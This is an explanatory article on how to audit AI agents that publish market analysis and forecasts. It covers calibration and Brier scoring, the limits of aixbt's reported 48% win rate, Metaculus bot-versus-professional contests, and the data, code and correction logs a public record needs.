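Random samples are likely to miss rare, disastrous errors. An agent that posts hourly, with five claims per post, makes 43,800 claims a year. If one claim in 10,000 is a disastrous error, the agent will publish about four a year, but a random audit of 300 claims has only a 3% chance of including one. Auditors therefore need to check every claim of fraud or default.

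An audit should count omissions and overconfident forecasts as well as false statements, because they can also be serious faults. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) lists failures in AI answers about cryptocurrencies. When asked which coins were reaching record highs that week, a system named only some of those in its data. When asked how a new listing on the exchange Binance would draw attention, a system gave precise price forecasts with no indication of uncertainty.

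### Scoring forecasts

A forecast can be scored only if it specifies an event, a deadline and a probability. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply. The forecasting company FutureSearch checks this by sorting forecasts into ten groups by probability and comparing the probabilities in each group with how often those events happened.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast informative, so researchers also use the Brier score. It is the average of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose three agents forecast whether each of 20 shares will rise this month, and 14 do:

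| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% for every share | Yes | 0.21 |
| 90% for ten shares, of which nine rise, and 50% for the other ten, of which five rise | Yes | 0.17 |
| 95% for every share | No, much too confident | 0.27 |

Only the agent with the lowest score distinguished between the shares. The overconfident agent scored worse than the 0.25 it would have received for saying 50% every time.

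Twenty forecasts are far too few to judge any of these agents. If 14 of 20 forecast events happen, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 46% to 88%. Good overall calibration can also hide bias in particular areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

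### aixbt's 416 picks

The best-known record of an agent's market picks doesn't contain enough information for this kind of scoring. According to BeInCrypto's *AI Agent AiXBT Shilled 416 Tokens With a 48% Win Rate*, 48% of the 416 tokens aixbt promoted rose afterward, and the average return was 19%.

If the picks were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate would be about 43% to 53%. Cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together, so the real uncertainty is larger. If the outcomes of any two picks had a correlation of just 0.05, the 416 picks would give about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 26% to 70%.

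The bigger problem is that BeInCrypto doesn't report what share of similar tokens rose over the same period, so readers can't tell whether aixbt's 48% is good. It would be a good result if 30% of similar tokens rose, but worse than picking at random if 60% did.

It gives no fixed horizon either. Khemani found that aixbt's posts pushed up prices, especially of AI tokens worth less than $100 million, but that most tokens returned to normal trading within hours. A pick could therefore count as a success after one hour and a failure after a week. The early rise may also be an effect of the post rather than evidence that the agent had spotted anything. A fair record would start from a price that readers could get, perhaps ten minutes after publication.

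The average return is just as hard to interpret. If it covers all 416 picks, the winners must have gained at least 40% on average, even if the losers lost nothing. A few huge gains could account for much of that. Khemani mentions that the token PIPPIN rose more than 600% after an aixbt post, and that gain alone would add about 1.4 percentage points to the average of 416 picks. The median return would show how a typical pick did.

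Finally, no full list of picks exists. An agent that sends 2,000 replies a day mentions many tokens, and whoever compiles the record decides which mentions count as recommendations. CryptoRank reports a different test, in which 117 of aixbt's picks returned an average of 24.18% over a short period and beat the general market. Both figures could be correct, because the lists and periods differ.

Even an accurate record of an agent's own trades may not show what its followers earned. Yu and colleagues found that the treasuries of 11 other crypto agents had paper gains of more than $30 million, while the 925,323 holders of the agents' tokens had collectively lost $191.7 million.

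### Bots against professional forecasters

A proper comparison fixes the questions in advance and scores everyone on the same ones. The forecasting site Metaculus runs such contests between AI systems and people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question.

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome. A gap of 0.26 points is equivalent to the professionals giving that outcome 50% and the bots 49.9%. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20.03 points, equivalent to 50% against 41%. The summer difference has a p-value of 0.935, so it is no evidence that the professionals were better, though it doesn't prove that the teams were equal.

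This is good evidence against dismissing a forecast because a machine made it. There is some evidence from finance too. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that a bot from the company Preseen beat every human in Metaculus's finance tournament, although luck plays a large part in any single contest.

However, the result doesn't apply to an ordinary market agent. Metaculus chose the bot team for its performance on other questions. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and the four best individual forecasters were all human. The questions are also short-term, as Good Judgment (which sells human forecasts) points out in *Not So Fast*, so they can't validate an agent's view of a share's five-year prospects.

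The contests also don't test explanations. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but that experts think it is still worse than the best humans on conditional ones, such as what would happen to share prices if a given party won an election. Causal claims, such as a market report's statement that a rate cut will lift bank shares, are even harder to score.

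A market agent also has to add something to the prices its readers can already see. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have outstanding forecasting records. Half the questions in each ForecastBench round come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters can see the current price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. An agent could therefore earn a respectable Brier score by repeating the market's odds without telling its readers anything new.

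### What a public record needs to contain

Few agents leave a record that would allow such an analysis. Future Shock, an AI newsletter run by a person and a bot, looked for others in August 2026. To qualify, an agent had to hold a continuing job, make decisions with consequences and leave a record that outsiders could inspect. Zinner (2026) reports in *We Went Looking for the Agentic Web* that only a handful of operations qualified.

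Zinner's examples include a shop in San Francisco and an online radio station that publishes its decisions in a logbook, but no publisher of market analysis. Another site, dreaming.press, had 1,860 articles, 1,024 of them dated July, but a human editor says he approves each one. Zinner concludes that volume is weak evidence of autonomy. The search was a broad scan by one newsletter and probably missed agents working inside companies, which have little reason to publish their failures.

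Future Shock's first operations report, published when the site was three days old, disclosed that the system had mistaken GitHub's login page for a list of popular software projects. This disclosure is useful because a market agent could make the same mistake with a data provider's login page, and a reader who knows that can ask how the operator checks for it.

For a stream of market analysis, a usable record would contain at least the following:

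| Item | What to publish | What it lets an outsider check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The source and time of every figure, with a saved copy where the licence allows | Whether a figure belongs to the right company and period |
| Code | The program behind each calculation | Whether the method fits the claim |
| Tests run | A log of every test, including those that found nothing | Whether the agent published only its most striking results |
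| Model version | The exact model and instructions used for each report | Whether an earlier audit still applies |
| Changes | A dated list of changes to models, data feeds and rules, and who made them | Which parts of the track record are comparable |
| Corrections | The old and new wording, the time of each and the severity of the error | How long serious errors stood, and so how many readers may have missed the correction |

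The operator must also fix each forecast's probability, horizon and benchmark at publication, and keep failed forecasts in the record. If data are confidential, as some of aixbt's are, the operator can give an independent auditor access and publish a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint can later show that nobody rewrote the record.

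Dominus's work on ForecastBench shows why the list of changes matters. The human experts' published score fell by 4.7 points in four months, although they had made their forecasts in July 2024 and never changed them. Dominus used the benchmark's public code and data to trace the fall to the way the benchmark rescales scores as new questions come in. Anyone with only the published scores could have concluded that the experts were getting worse.
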